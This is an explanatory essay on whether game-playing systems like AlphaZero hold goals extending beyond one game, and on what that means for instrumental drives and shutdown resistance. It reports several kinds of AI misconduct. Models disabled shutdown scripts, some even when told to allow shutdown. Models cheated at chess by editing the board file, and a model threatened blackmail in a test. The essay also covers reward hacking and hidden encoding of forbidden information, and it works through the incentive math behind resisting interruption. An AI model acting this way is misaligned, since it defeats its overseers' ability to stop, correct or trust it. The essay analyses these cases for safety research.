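Reinforcement learning can produce the player in the bottom right corner. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on *trials*, each a series of episodes in the same environment, to maximize the total discounted reward over the whole trial. The network received its past actions and rewards as input, along with a signal that marked the end of each episode, and it kept its internal state from one episode to the next. They reset this state at the end of each trial and began the next trial in a new environment. Training changed the weights slowly over many trials, but the network could adapt within a trial without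 any change to its weights.

Such a network needs to explore, though nobody programs it to. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this need follows from the objective, because a network that works out its environment early earns more reward in the remaining episodes.

In their best-known kind of test, Duan and colleagues gave the network a row of slot machines, called *arms*, each of which paid out 1 with its own unknown probability. One pull counts as one episode. A player who cared only about the current pull would always choose the arm that looked best so far, and the researchers included this "greedy" strategy in their comparison. These are the average total payouts with 10 arms:

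| Number of pulls | Random | Greedy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 432.5 |

The greedy player has a perfect memory and no cross-episode preference. It does nearly as well as the trained network over 10 pulls, when there is little time to benefit from exploring, but much worse over 500. To do so much better over 500 pulls, the network must sometimes have chosen an arm that looked worse at that moment. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the 463.7 earned by a strategy that mathematicians had designed for such problems.

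The researchers' other well-known result, on mazes, is weaker evidence of a cross-episode preference than it seems. An agent had to find a target in a small maze that it saw only from the inside, and then had a second attempt at the same maze. Its successful attempts took an average of 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second route was no longer than the first. This shows memory between episodes. But an agent that cared only about the current attempt would also have searched the maze the first time, because it had no other way to find the target, and would have used what it remembered the second time. The slot machines can distinguish such an agent from one with a cross-episode preference, because exploring them can mean giving up immediate reward. The maze agent also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

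A trial is to these networks what a game is to AlphaZero. Their internal state doesn't survive the trial, and their objective doesn't count reward from the next one. The same is true of GNU Backgammon and its matches. In each case the designers moved the point at which the goal ends but didn't remove it.

DeepMind could have trained AlphaZero with a ten-game match as one episode and added the match score to the network's input. This training would directly reward playing to the match score, as human players do, whereas training on single games might produce such play only by accident. If a goal had to last longer than one game, the match-trained program would have a goal and AlphaZero would not, even though both would choose moves by the same kind of search and would differ mainly in whether +1 stood for winning a match or a game.

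## Whether a goal confined to one game gives reasons to resist shutdown

How long a goal lasts may not decide whether a system has one, but it does affect what else the system has reason to do. People who worry about advanced AI often argue that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Staying on would then be an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it helps achieve another. The best-known version of the argument concerns a robot that plays chess.

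The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. Without such care, he wrote, it would have "drives" to resist shutdown, break into other computers, copy itself and gather resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. His robot is a thought experiment and very different from Stockfish. It can act in the world, understands its own workings, and always picks the action with the best expected result by its own standard. The argument depends on exactly what the robot's final goal is because, as Drexler points out, an instrumental goal needs a final goal to serve.

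### One game or many

Omohundro has told the story many times, with slightly different wordings of the goal. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AI and the Future of Human Morality* (2009), the robot's one goal is to play good games of chess, and if someone unplugs it, "its entire future of chess playing disappears". In his conference talk of the same month, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he says that a robot that someone turns off "plays no more games of chess". In an article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, the robot judges every choice by whether it will lead to winning more games.

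His slides for *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) define the goal most exactly, as the "sum of the ratings of opponents it beats". Every win adds to the total, so three wins against novices rated 1,000 are worth more than one win against a world champion rated 2,800. This robot would look for more games, as *Chess bots do not have goals* predicts a player determined to win would do.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) considers the goal of winning "as many games of chess as possible" against good players. The journal article that post draws on contains Omohundro's most quoted line, which appears in the press release *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?* and states that in a future where someone has unplugged the robot, it "cannot play or win any games of chess". Being unplugged in this way works against the robot's goal only if that goal includes future games.

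The robot's goal is ambiguous in only one version of the argument, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where it is "to play good chess". This might mean playing well in whatever games it happens to play. If only its average quality of play mattered, the robot would lose nothing by being turned off after forty excellent games. But Omohundro then argues that the robot would play no chess while off, which is a reason to stay on only if more chess is better than less. He adds that the robot should copy itself if the copies would play more chess, so he clearly means the total amount of good chess.

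Every version therefore depends on a preference that extends beyond a single game, which AlphaZero's objective does not include. His slides list five drives, and all of them become weaker if the robot cares only about its current game.

| Drive | Robot that counts all its wins | Robot that cares only about this game |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | At any time, because all its future games are at stake | Only during the game, and only if shutdown would cost it the game |
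| Gathering resources | Without limit, to play more and better chess | Only what it can use before the game ends |
| Copying itself | Copies can play more games | Only if a copy helps in this game, for example as a backup |
| Resisting a new goal, such as playing checkers | The new goal would take time from chess | Only if the change would come during the game |
| Improving its algorithms | The improvement helps in every later game | Only if the improvement comes in time |

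Omohundro says that an improvement uses resources only once but benefits the system for the rest of its life. This is a weak reason for a player with two hours left on the clock to improve itself.

### What shutdown costs the robot

The table shows that a one-game goal reduces the incentive to resist shutdown but doesn't always remove it. For example, suppose a robot wins 95% of the games it plays to the end, and there is a 10% chance that someone will unplug it during the current game. A win scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

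If an interrupted game counts as a failure, the robot's chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If it could prevent anyone from unplugging it, the chance would be 0.95. Preventing the interruption is therefore worth 0.095 of a win to the robot, even though its goal covers only this one game.

If the organisers instead void an interrupted game and replay it later, the robot has a 0.95 chance of winning either way, so it gains nothing by preventing the interruption.

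The general rule covers both cases. Let $r$ be the risk of an interruption, $w$ the robot's chance of winning if it plays on, and $u$ the value it gives to an interruption. If it does nothing, it can expect $(1-r)w + ru$. If it prevents the interruption, it can expect $w$. The difference is

$$\text{gain from resisting} = w - \big[(1-r)\,w + r\,u\big] = r\,(w-u).$$

The robot's gain from preventing the interruption is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 when $u = 0$ and zero when $u = 0.95$. Suppose the robot has blundered and its chance of winning has fallen to 0.2, but a void game and a fresh start would restore it to 0.95. The gain is then 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.95) = −0.075, so the robot has a reason to cause its own shutdown.

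After the last move, a robot that cares only about this game gains nothing by staying on, because the result is fixed. A robot that counts its wins and expects to play 1,000 more games would lose 950 expected wins if someone unplugged it for good, which is 10,000 times what the one-game robot stood to gain in the middle of its game. If the second robot instead gave the next game a weight of 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and so on, the same 1,000 games would be worth about 8.6 wins.

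The size of the gain matters because resisting usually has drawbacks. If arguing with the operator used up so much of the one-game robot's clock that its chance of winning fell to 0.85, it would do better to ignore him and accept the 10% risk of shutdown. For a robot with 950 wins at stake, losing the current game would matter little. A small deterrent could therefore stop the one-game robot from resisting but fail to stop the other.

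The same incentive arises outside chess. In *AI Alignment*, a MIRI talk by Yudkowsky, a robot has to fill a cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Switching the robot off halfway through would leave its utility at 0, so it has the same reason to resist as the chess robot whose interrupted games count as failures. Its goal may also be harder to finish than a chess game, because a full cauldron can leak, while a checkmate can't be undone once the game is over. A robot that wanted the cauldron to be full would therefore have some reason to stay and guard it.

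### A robot that plays one match and stops

Omohundro himself considered a system with a bounded goal in his March 2008 talk. He said he had thought it would be trivial to design a smart system that was certain to be harmless. It would run only on particular hardware and only for one year, play the world champion at the end, and then turn itself off. It would treat leaving its machine or failing to turn itself off as a terrible outcome.

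Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out a possible flaw that Omohundro says shook him. When the time comes to shut down, the robot can't be certain that it has done its job. Its opponent might have been an impostor, the match might have been a simulation, or less than a year might have passed. If a mistaken shutdown would be bad enough, even a small doubt gives the robot a reason to stay on and investigate, which could use a great deal of resources.

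How much the doubt matters depends on what the robot stands to gain and lose. If winning the match is worth 1 and the robot is 99.9% sure that it has won, checking can raise its expected score by at most 0.001. If the penalty for staying on past the deadline is 0.01, it should turn itself off. Shulman's objection is strongest if there is no penalty for staying on, or if the robot doubts that the deadline has passed, because then it also doubts that the penalty applies.

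To get around this, Omohundro considered giving the robot no utility at all if the world turned out to be different from what its designers believed. But such a robot would have no reason to find out that its designers were wrong, since it would get no utility in that case, and it would do better to act as if they were right. He found it disturbing that a system's desires could affect how it handles evidence.

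Tim Tyler, who discusses Omohundro's talk in *Stopping Superintelligence*, thinks this problem is fairly tractable. He says that a well-built agent would not refuse to shut down without good evidence for its doubts. He also notes that designers control how much value the agent gives to being off, and that they could keep this equal to the expected value of being on "at all times". In the formula above, $u$ would then always equal $w$, so the gain from resisting would be zero. The value has to change with the position, because a fixed value of 0.95 would suit the blundering robot at the start of the game but give it a reason to shut itself down later.

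One remaining difficulty, according to Tyler, is that an agent might set up other machines or hire people to carry on its work before turning itself off. Designers also have to decide whether the agent should care about anything after its switch-off date. If it does, it has a reason to arrange for others to look after things once it is off, and if it doesn't, it can push its problems past that date. Tyler gives the example of an agent that cares about nothing after 2100 and so is careless with waste that will do harm later.

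A robot that cares only about a single game has no reason to keep running after the game ends. It would ruin its own hardware if that helped it win, and it wouldn't care what happened to the room afterwards. A robot with goals that extend further into the future would be more careful, at least with its equipment.

### Why chess engines don't resist

In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, an essay for Human Progress, Boudry objects that real chess programs don't behave like Omohundro's robot, because no engine will resist being switched off or rebooted, even if it is about to deliver mate. He adapts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead to "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". He attributes the engine's lack of resistance to its goal, which he calls "circumscribed, myopic, and boxed into one particular game".

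A goal confined to one game only partly explains why a game engine doesn't resist shutdown. An engine one move from mate would have an especially good reason to prevent an interruption if its goal were to win that game and an interrupted game counted as a failure. It does nothing because its model doesn't include the possibility that someone might switch it off, and none of its available actions would affect whether they do.

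In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley discusses MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also had to learn how its games work. He points out that MuZero doesn't know people can shut it down and couldn't stop them, so what it wants makes no difference to whether it would resist.

AlphaZero's search includes no position in which the system has been shut down. In the example with a 10% risk of shutdown, it would estimate its chance of winning at 0.95 with or without the risk, although the risk lowers the true chance to 0.855.

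A small change to the rules would supply both missing conditions. Suppose that in a new variant of chess, there is a 10% chance that somebody will unplug the program, which counts as a loss, but either player can prevent this by using a turn to lock the door. The program's input shows whether the door is locked. If using the turn lowers its chance of winning an uninterrupted game from 0.95 to 0.93, locking the door is worth it, because leaving it unlocked gives only a 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 chance of winning. An AlphaZero trained on this variant would presumably learn to lock the door early in the game, just as it learned to castle. Its goal would still be confined to one game. If interrupted games were void, it wouldn't lock the door, because that would only lower its chance of winning.

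Boudry's proposals for safe design are better than his explanation of the engine. He says the goals people give AI systems should always be conditional and time-bounded, so that a system pursues them only while it is running and subject to further instructions. The time limit alone would not be enough, as the one-game robot shows. The condition "only while you are running" matters more, because it makes an interruption neutral, like a void game.

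He also suggests a clause under which any resistance would set the system's reward to zero. If the robot knows that this will always happen, it will accept the 10% risk. If its designers notice resistance only with probability $d$, resisting is worth $0.95 \times (1-d)$, which is less than 0.855 only if $d$ is more than 0.1. The robot with 950 wins at stake would be much harder to deter. Omohundro's article on the Self-Aware Systems website describes a further problem with prohibitions. If designers gave the robot a revulsion against going within ten feet of a cash machine, it might rob people eleven feet away. If they forbade it to take things by force, it might hire someone else to do so. A ban on resisting shutdown would need a definition of resistance that covered similar workarounds.

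In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could develop the drives Omohundro describes, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They think he gives strong evidence for the weak claim but that the strong one needs further assumptions, since many humans, for example, make little effort to become more rational or to gain power. They also suggest treating his robot as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics, and asking how a particular design differs from it. AlphaZero differs in its goal, its model of the world and its actions, and any one of these differences would be enough to prevent it from resisting shutdown after a game.

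### Goals defined only on the board

One critic of Omohundro goes further and argues that a chess program could never acquire such drives, however much computing power it had. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, notes that people define the space of possibilities a program searches, which for a chess program is the game of chess. It argues that the program's goal has meaning only relative to this space, so it makes no sense to suppose that the program would pursue the goal by stepping outside it.

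The author considers the reply that designers might give a program a wider space of actions, but says this begs the question. On this view, if people taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it would be unsurprising for the drone to kill its opponent.

This argument is right about AlphaZero's search, which can't consider stealing money for more processors because none of its positions contains money or processors. But it makes safety depend on how well the designers have drawn the boundary, and the boundary they have in mind may differ from the one in the machine. Chess moves are also physical events in a computer. They use memory and time, and they can have effects that the program doesn't represent.

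In a class competition in the 1990s, students wrote programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program, evolved through simulated natural selection, won many games by making legal moves extremely far from the other pieces. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to expand their internal models of the board to fit the move, so they crashed and lost. This strategy could evolve without the program having any information about memory, because selection required only a count of wins.

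A forum commenter once described how a program like AlphaZero might learn to shut down other programs without representing them. Suppose its search tree can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system then shuts down other programs to free some. The search then has more memory, and the program plays better. If this improvement influenced training, the program might learn to favour positions that lead to huge trees, and so cause more shutdowns. The commenter admits that the effect might be too small to stand out from the noise in training. It is very unlikely to have arisen in AlphaZero's training, because each move had a fixed budget of 800 simulations, and any programmer could prevent it with a firm limit on memory.

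Leaks of this kind also matter for shutdown. If a lab's computers tended to crash during very long games, and the training program scored those games as losses, training would favour quick wins. To an observer, the program might seem to be hurrying to finish before anyone could switch it off, even though nothing in its network represented a computer or a crash. The search-space argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to what a program can plan, not to what training can reward.

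### Programs with more than a board

Some game-playing programs have been able to affect whether the game continues. In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. It looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise during play, such as the score. Then it tried sequences of button presses in a simulated console and chose those that made the numbers rise.

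The program played Tetris badly. It piled up blocks almost anywhere because placing a block earned a few points. Just before the pile reached the top of the screen, which would have ended the game, the program paused the game and never resumed it.

This program met the conditions that AlphaZero does not. It could simulate the game ending, its objective scored that outcome badly, and it could prevent it by pressing pause. Murphy hadn't given it a goal of surviving, and its objective covered only the current game of Tetris. Pause was one of the buttons on the controller, so pressing it was within the program's search space. Pausing prevented a loss in the game, but anybody could still have switched off the computer.

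Language models have a much wider range of actions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several models to win against Stockfish, which they had very little chance of doing by ordinary play, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tried to cheat without any hint from the researchers, for example by editing the file that recorded the position to give themselves a winning one. Some older models tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

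The task was to win one game, so a goal that ends with the game can still lead a system to do much more than choose moves while the game lasts. The instruction to win didn't include the rules of fair play that a human opponent would take for granted. The models could also type any command, so their search wasn't limited to the chess position. The MIRI staff member who said that chess programs are safe because they have few possible outputs would have expected something like this.

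Later in 2025, Palisade tested shutdown directly by giving models a series of simple mathematics problems and warning them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes altered or disabled the shutdown program and kept working, some even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This is close to the case of the robot whose interrupted games count as failures, because the shutdown would interrupt the task, short as it was, and the models had a description of the shutdown program and the means to change it.

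Two researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might simply have been trying to finish their assigned task. When the researchers clearly instructed them that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped interfering with shutdown. The new instruction changed the value of an interruption in the calculation, but not the models' abilities. Palisade found that clearer instructions helped in its own tests but didn't always remove the behaviour.

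Boudry's essay discusses a test in which Anthropic's model Claude managed the email of a fictional company. Claude learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry reads this as role-play, because the scenario was full of heavy hints and a model that has learned from human stories will continue a story about intrigue in the usual way. He still advises against giving such systems free access to email and bank accounts, because acting out a threat can do the same harm as meaning it.

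Some of the models Palisade tested were more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers told them they would never run again, which doesn't fit the idea that they only wanted to finish their task. Running again later has no effect on the current task, so a goal confined to that task gives a model no extra reason to resist. The models may have been drawing on what people write about death, as Boudry's reading would suggest, or they may have had some preference about what happened after the task.

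## Whether training on single games can produce goals that outlast them

Some of the models in Palisade's shutdown tests behaved as if they had a stake in what happened after their task was over, although their developers presumably didn't train them to have one. This raises the question of whether training that rewards one bounded task at a time can produce goals that outlast the task. AlphaZero's training is simple enough to check for such an effect.

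### What one game teaches the next network

In the training that Silver and colleagues designed, each game helps shape the network that plays later ones. A program whose goal was to win across all its games would therefore play an unusual opening that lowered its chance of winning the current game from 50% to 40%, if the resulting positions taught the network something useful for thousands of later games.

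Training would never reward the system for playing a losing opening to learn something useful for later games. When a game ends, the training program labels every position with only that game's result. If the opening loses, the network learns to rate its positions lower, and the search visits them less. If later games go better because of what the network learned, the improvement appears in the labels of positions from those games, and the opening gets no credit.

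Self-play also keeps the average result at zero however strong the network becomes, so a program that added up the results of both sides would gain nothing by improving.

AlphaGo Zero's training judged networks on more than a single game, because a challenger replaced the best network only if it passed a 400-game test against it. A network would therefore have stayed the best for longer if its challengers had learned nothing from its self-play games. This advantage was very weak, because a challenger that failed the test still kept what it had learned. AlphaZero's training had no such test.

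### Two meanings of "episode"

People call a game of chess an episode because it has an obvious beginning and end. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode* in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later. He contrasts it with the *incentivized episode*, the span of time over which training actively penalizes a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because nothing that happens after training can affect the weights.

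For AlphaZero, an episode is one game, and training rewards moves only for their effects within that game. But developers can't make these two periods match just by choosing what to call an episode. A language model learns by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, so developers might call each prediction an episode. However, the model reuses its earlier computations when it predicts later words, so training also rewards it for computing things early that will only be useful later.

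Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If its developers call each day an episode, whether the agent learns to take the point depends on the training method. Researchers had already run a very similar experiment.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In each round it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the round before:

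| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent cannot see its previous move, and the researchers set the discount factor to 0, so training counts only the current round's reward. Each round is meant to be an episode, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should defect.

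With an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect. The reason is the same as for AlphaZero. The benefit of cooperating comes one round later, and the algorithm credits it to whatever the agent does in that round.

The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a second process that adjusts the results of the first. They used population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. It ranked the agents by their reward in the last round of each interval. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but the agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals. (The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.)

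An agent that has been cooperating gains a point in the last round from its past cooperation. The outer loop compares rewards regardless of which action earned them, so it tends to copy agents that habitually cooperate. In a control experiment whose outer loop maximized total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when an interval lasted more than one round.

Q-learning, the method that passed credit back from move to move in the noughts-and-crosses example, sometimes failed the test without any outer loop. When the discount factor is 0, it only keeps an average of the reward each action has earned. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent came to cooperate most of the time. The researchers had to start it off with a bad experience of defecting to get this result, but in longer runs the cooperation persisted for 50,000 rounds.

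The average reward for each action explains how this can happen. The agent usually takes the action with the higher average, but it takes the other one in about 5% of rounds. If it mostly defects, its defections usually follow other defections, so its average for defecting is 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 0.5 = −0.45. If it mostly cooperates, its average for cooperating is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05. An occasional defection then earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches to it. But each further defection in a row earns −0.5, so the average soon falls and the agent switches back. It therefore cooperates most of the time, although its training never counts future rewards.

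Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. The incentive to cooperate was present in every version of the experiment, and the choice of algorithm determined whether it stayed hidden. They could also hide it again by moving the agents between copies of the environment after every round, so that each agent's cooperation benefited another agent. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary algorithm's level, though with 10 agents and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

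The remedy did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more, which made them easier to predict.

### Selection among players

Developers of game-playing systems also use outer loops. Carlsmith gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the last game. If agents could do better in the last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour those that did.

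DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained in a league where results determined which opponents an agent met next, but not which agents the system copied. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes twelve agents that trained for 44 days. The system regularly added frozen copies of them to a pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900 players. Like AlphaZero, the agents received +1, 0 or −1 for each game, without discounting, but they also received some rewards for following human strategies. The three main agents kept learning throughout. The others trained to find weaknesses, and the system periodically reset them to their starting weights, which erased what they had learned.

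The league therefore lacks the step that produced cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiment, but it does link one game to the next. In about half of its games, a main agent met past players chosen to be difficult for it. If the agent's chance of beating an opponent is $x$, the opponent's weight in the draw is $(1-x)^p$, where $p$ is a constant. An agent that wanted to win as many games as possible could exploit this by losing to weak opponents on purpose, so that it would face them more often later.

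Suppose there are only two opponents and $p$ is 2. The agent can beat the weak one 95% of the time and the strong one 50% of the time. If it tries to win every game, the weights are 0.0025 and 0.25, so it meets the weak opponent in only 1% of its games and wins 50.5% overall. If it throws enough games to lower its win rate against the weak opponent to 70%, that opponent's weight rises to 0.09. The agent then meets it in 26% of its games and wins 55% overall.

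AlphaStar's training would not teach an agent to lose on purpose to get easier opponents, because the algorithm scores each such loss as −1 and gives no credit for the easier games that follow.

DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena, came closer to the experiment. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents in five-minute games between teams of two. Each agent had its own internal reward, a table of values for 13 scoring events, such as capturing a flag. The system periodically compared pairs of agents, and the losing agent copied the better one's weights, internal rewards and training settings, with some random changes.

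This is the same kind of outer loop, and it selects for winning over many games. It could in principle reward an agent for influencing later games, if the agent had some way to do it. The games also train the agent's rivals, so an agent whose play taught them nothing useful might gain on them. But that would be very hard to learn, because every game took place on a newly generated map, the other players came from the whole population, and the system waited 1,000 games after each set of changes before changing the agent again. Krueger and colleagues saw the effect mostly with large populations and frequent replacement, so any such pressure on the Capture the Flag agents was probably weak.

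*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains partly against a league of fixed size. At intervals, the current version plays every member and replaces the lowest-rated one if it has a higher rating. As with AlphaStar, this selection changes the program's opponents, but the program continues training from its own weights.

Researchers also act as an outer loop when they try different training methods and keep the ones that work. Carlsmith regards this as a real source of selection, but one too weak to matter much. AlphaGo Zero's developers used an automated method to tune the settings of its search. Krueger and colleagues point out that an outer loop that adjusts only settings has much less control than one that copies weights, because it can't directly select the weights that produce a particular behaviour.

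### Goals that training neither rewards nor removes

Training can also produce goals that it doesn't reward. Carlsmith calls a goal *beyond-episode* if it concerns what happens after the incentivized episode. Suppose a system is trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. A system that wanted as many coins as possible for all time would do as well as one that wanted coins only in the current episode, as long as getting coins now never conflicted with getting more later. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected people for their effects a trillion years from now, though some people care about that future.

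One reason training on single games might produce goals that outlast them is that a time limit may be an extra thing to learn. If a system learns to want the solution to a mathematics problem during five-minute episodes, nothing obvious makes it stop wanting the solution after five minutes. A system that does learn a limit might measure it in simulation steps or words in a conversation instead of hours, so the limit might not fall at the same point when the system works in the real world.

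The main reason not to expect training on single games to produce goals that outlast them is that training penalizes such a goal whenever it leads the system to give up reward in the current episode. In Carlsmith's example, a system given five minutes to solve a problem instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century, and gets no reward.

The penalty depends on how often the two goals conflict. In the earlier example, a chess program's opponent offers it ten easy games tomorrow if it loses today's. If such offers occurred in training and only today's result counted, accepting one in a game the program could have won would lower its score from +1 to −1. If offers came in every tenth game, a program that accepted them would score 0.2 points less per game on average, and training would probably remove the preference. If they came once in 10,000 games, the loss would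 be 0.0002 points per game, which training could easily miss.

Developers can make such offers deliberately, and Carlsmith thinks this would often work on a system that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A system that did understand might refuse because accepting would lead its developers to change its goal, so they would learn much less from its refusal.

AlphaZero never received such an offer, so its training did not discourage it from caring about later games. It lacks that preference because its design confines its search and inputs to the current game. A system with a wider view of the world, trained on the same results, would not have these limits, so the absence of an incentive to form a lasting goal would be much weaker evidence that it had none.

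### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also deliberately shorten the time span that training rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defence against *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It mainly addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one.

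Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the whole return that follows it. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps only the immediate reward, $r_t$, and replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

$$r_t + A_t ,$$

where $A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In chess, a grandmaster might grade each move, and training would never use the result of the game.

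Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then the program itself, and its reward for the program depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

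In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances more critically. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

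The last setting was a grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both boxes in for 2 points. This experiment directly varied the number of steps over which agents optimized reward. Agents that optimized one step at a time never learned to block the camera, and learning to do so became more likely as the number of steps grew.

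The approval must not come from the action's results. When the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and based the approval on the score of the copy's decision, the model learned to pass the nationality on to the copy.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. It also removes only an incentive, so a model could still carry out a longer plan because of a goal it acquired elsewhere, perhaps from the character its developers tried to give it. MONA would probably limit skill too. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would be unlikely to find it. Giving up that skill would be pointless in Go, where the result leaves no doubt about who won. Farquhar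 and colleagues recommend the method for future systems whose work people can't reliably judge, not for the systems of 2025.

MONA also shows that a task can last much longer than the period over which the agent is trained to maximize reward. A MONA agent can carry out a long plan one approved step at a time because the overseer supplies the foresight.

### From winning games to finishing projects

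In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler uses AlphaZero as an example of a system that is already superintelligent in a narrow domain. He describes AI systems as providing services, which they complete with limited time and resources. Some of these systems are agents, he says, but they would pursue "bounded tasks with bounded goals".

His 2026 essay for AI Prospects extends this to very large projects. Drexler uses the term *responsive agency* for systems that apply their intelligence when given a task or a role, and he thinks it can work at every scale. Some systems would propose plans, people would choose among them, other systems would carry out parts of the chosen plan with limited authority, and others would monitor the results. Drexler says he only needs to show that such arrangements can exist, while his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would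 become dangerous.

AlphaZero is good evidence that a system can be better than any human at something difficult without a goal that outlasts the task. It is weaker evidence that a system could carry out a large project without one. A game of chess ends by itself with an undisputed result, and the board then resets. The program never has to work out what the task is or remember it from one week to the next. A company developing a drug has to do both, and its project has no automatic end, undisputed result or reset.

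Soares thinks the difference matters a great deal. His post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* defines wanting by what a system reliably brings about. It discusses people's observations that the AI of 2023 was bad at long projects, such as large and novel engineering work, and that it didn't seem to want much. He calls these "more-or-less the same fact". A long project in a complicated world keeps running into surprises, and to finish it, a system has to return to the same target after each one. His early example of this is good chess play.

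AI agents have become much better at long projects since then. On Soares's definition, this almost automatically means that they want more, and he says the point seems nearly tautological to him. An agent that works for hours and gets past many obstacles therefore illustrates his claim but is a poor test of it. Its persistence also gives no evidence about what it will do after the work is done, because an agent can overcome every obstacle to a task and then stop.

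Yudkowsky and Soares make a more testable claim in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that harder problems will require more driven systems, and that AI companies will build them because they want the problems solved. They think a system with good intuitions about drugs might cure some diseases, but that curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic one. They see early signs of this drive in OpenAI's model o1, which was trained to solve many kinds of puzzles. In a computer-security test, the server o1 was supposed to break into was not running, and o1 found a way to start it. So tenacity learned on one kind of problem can carry over to another, which chess training has never produced, though o1 was still only trying to complete that one test.

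Drexler could accept all of this about single tasks, but he and Soares disagree about what has to keep the goal fixed over a long project. Soares expects the AI system itself to do it. In Drexler's arrangement, people and written plans would do it, with AI systems working on one part at a time, much as DeepMind's staff decided which matches AlphaZero would play. Such arrangements can work, since large organizations already use them. But companies may not choose them if a single persistent agent is faster or cheaper, and MONA probably makes AI systems less skilled, which suggests that keeping people's judgement in charge will sometimes reduce performance.

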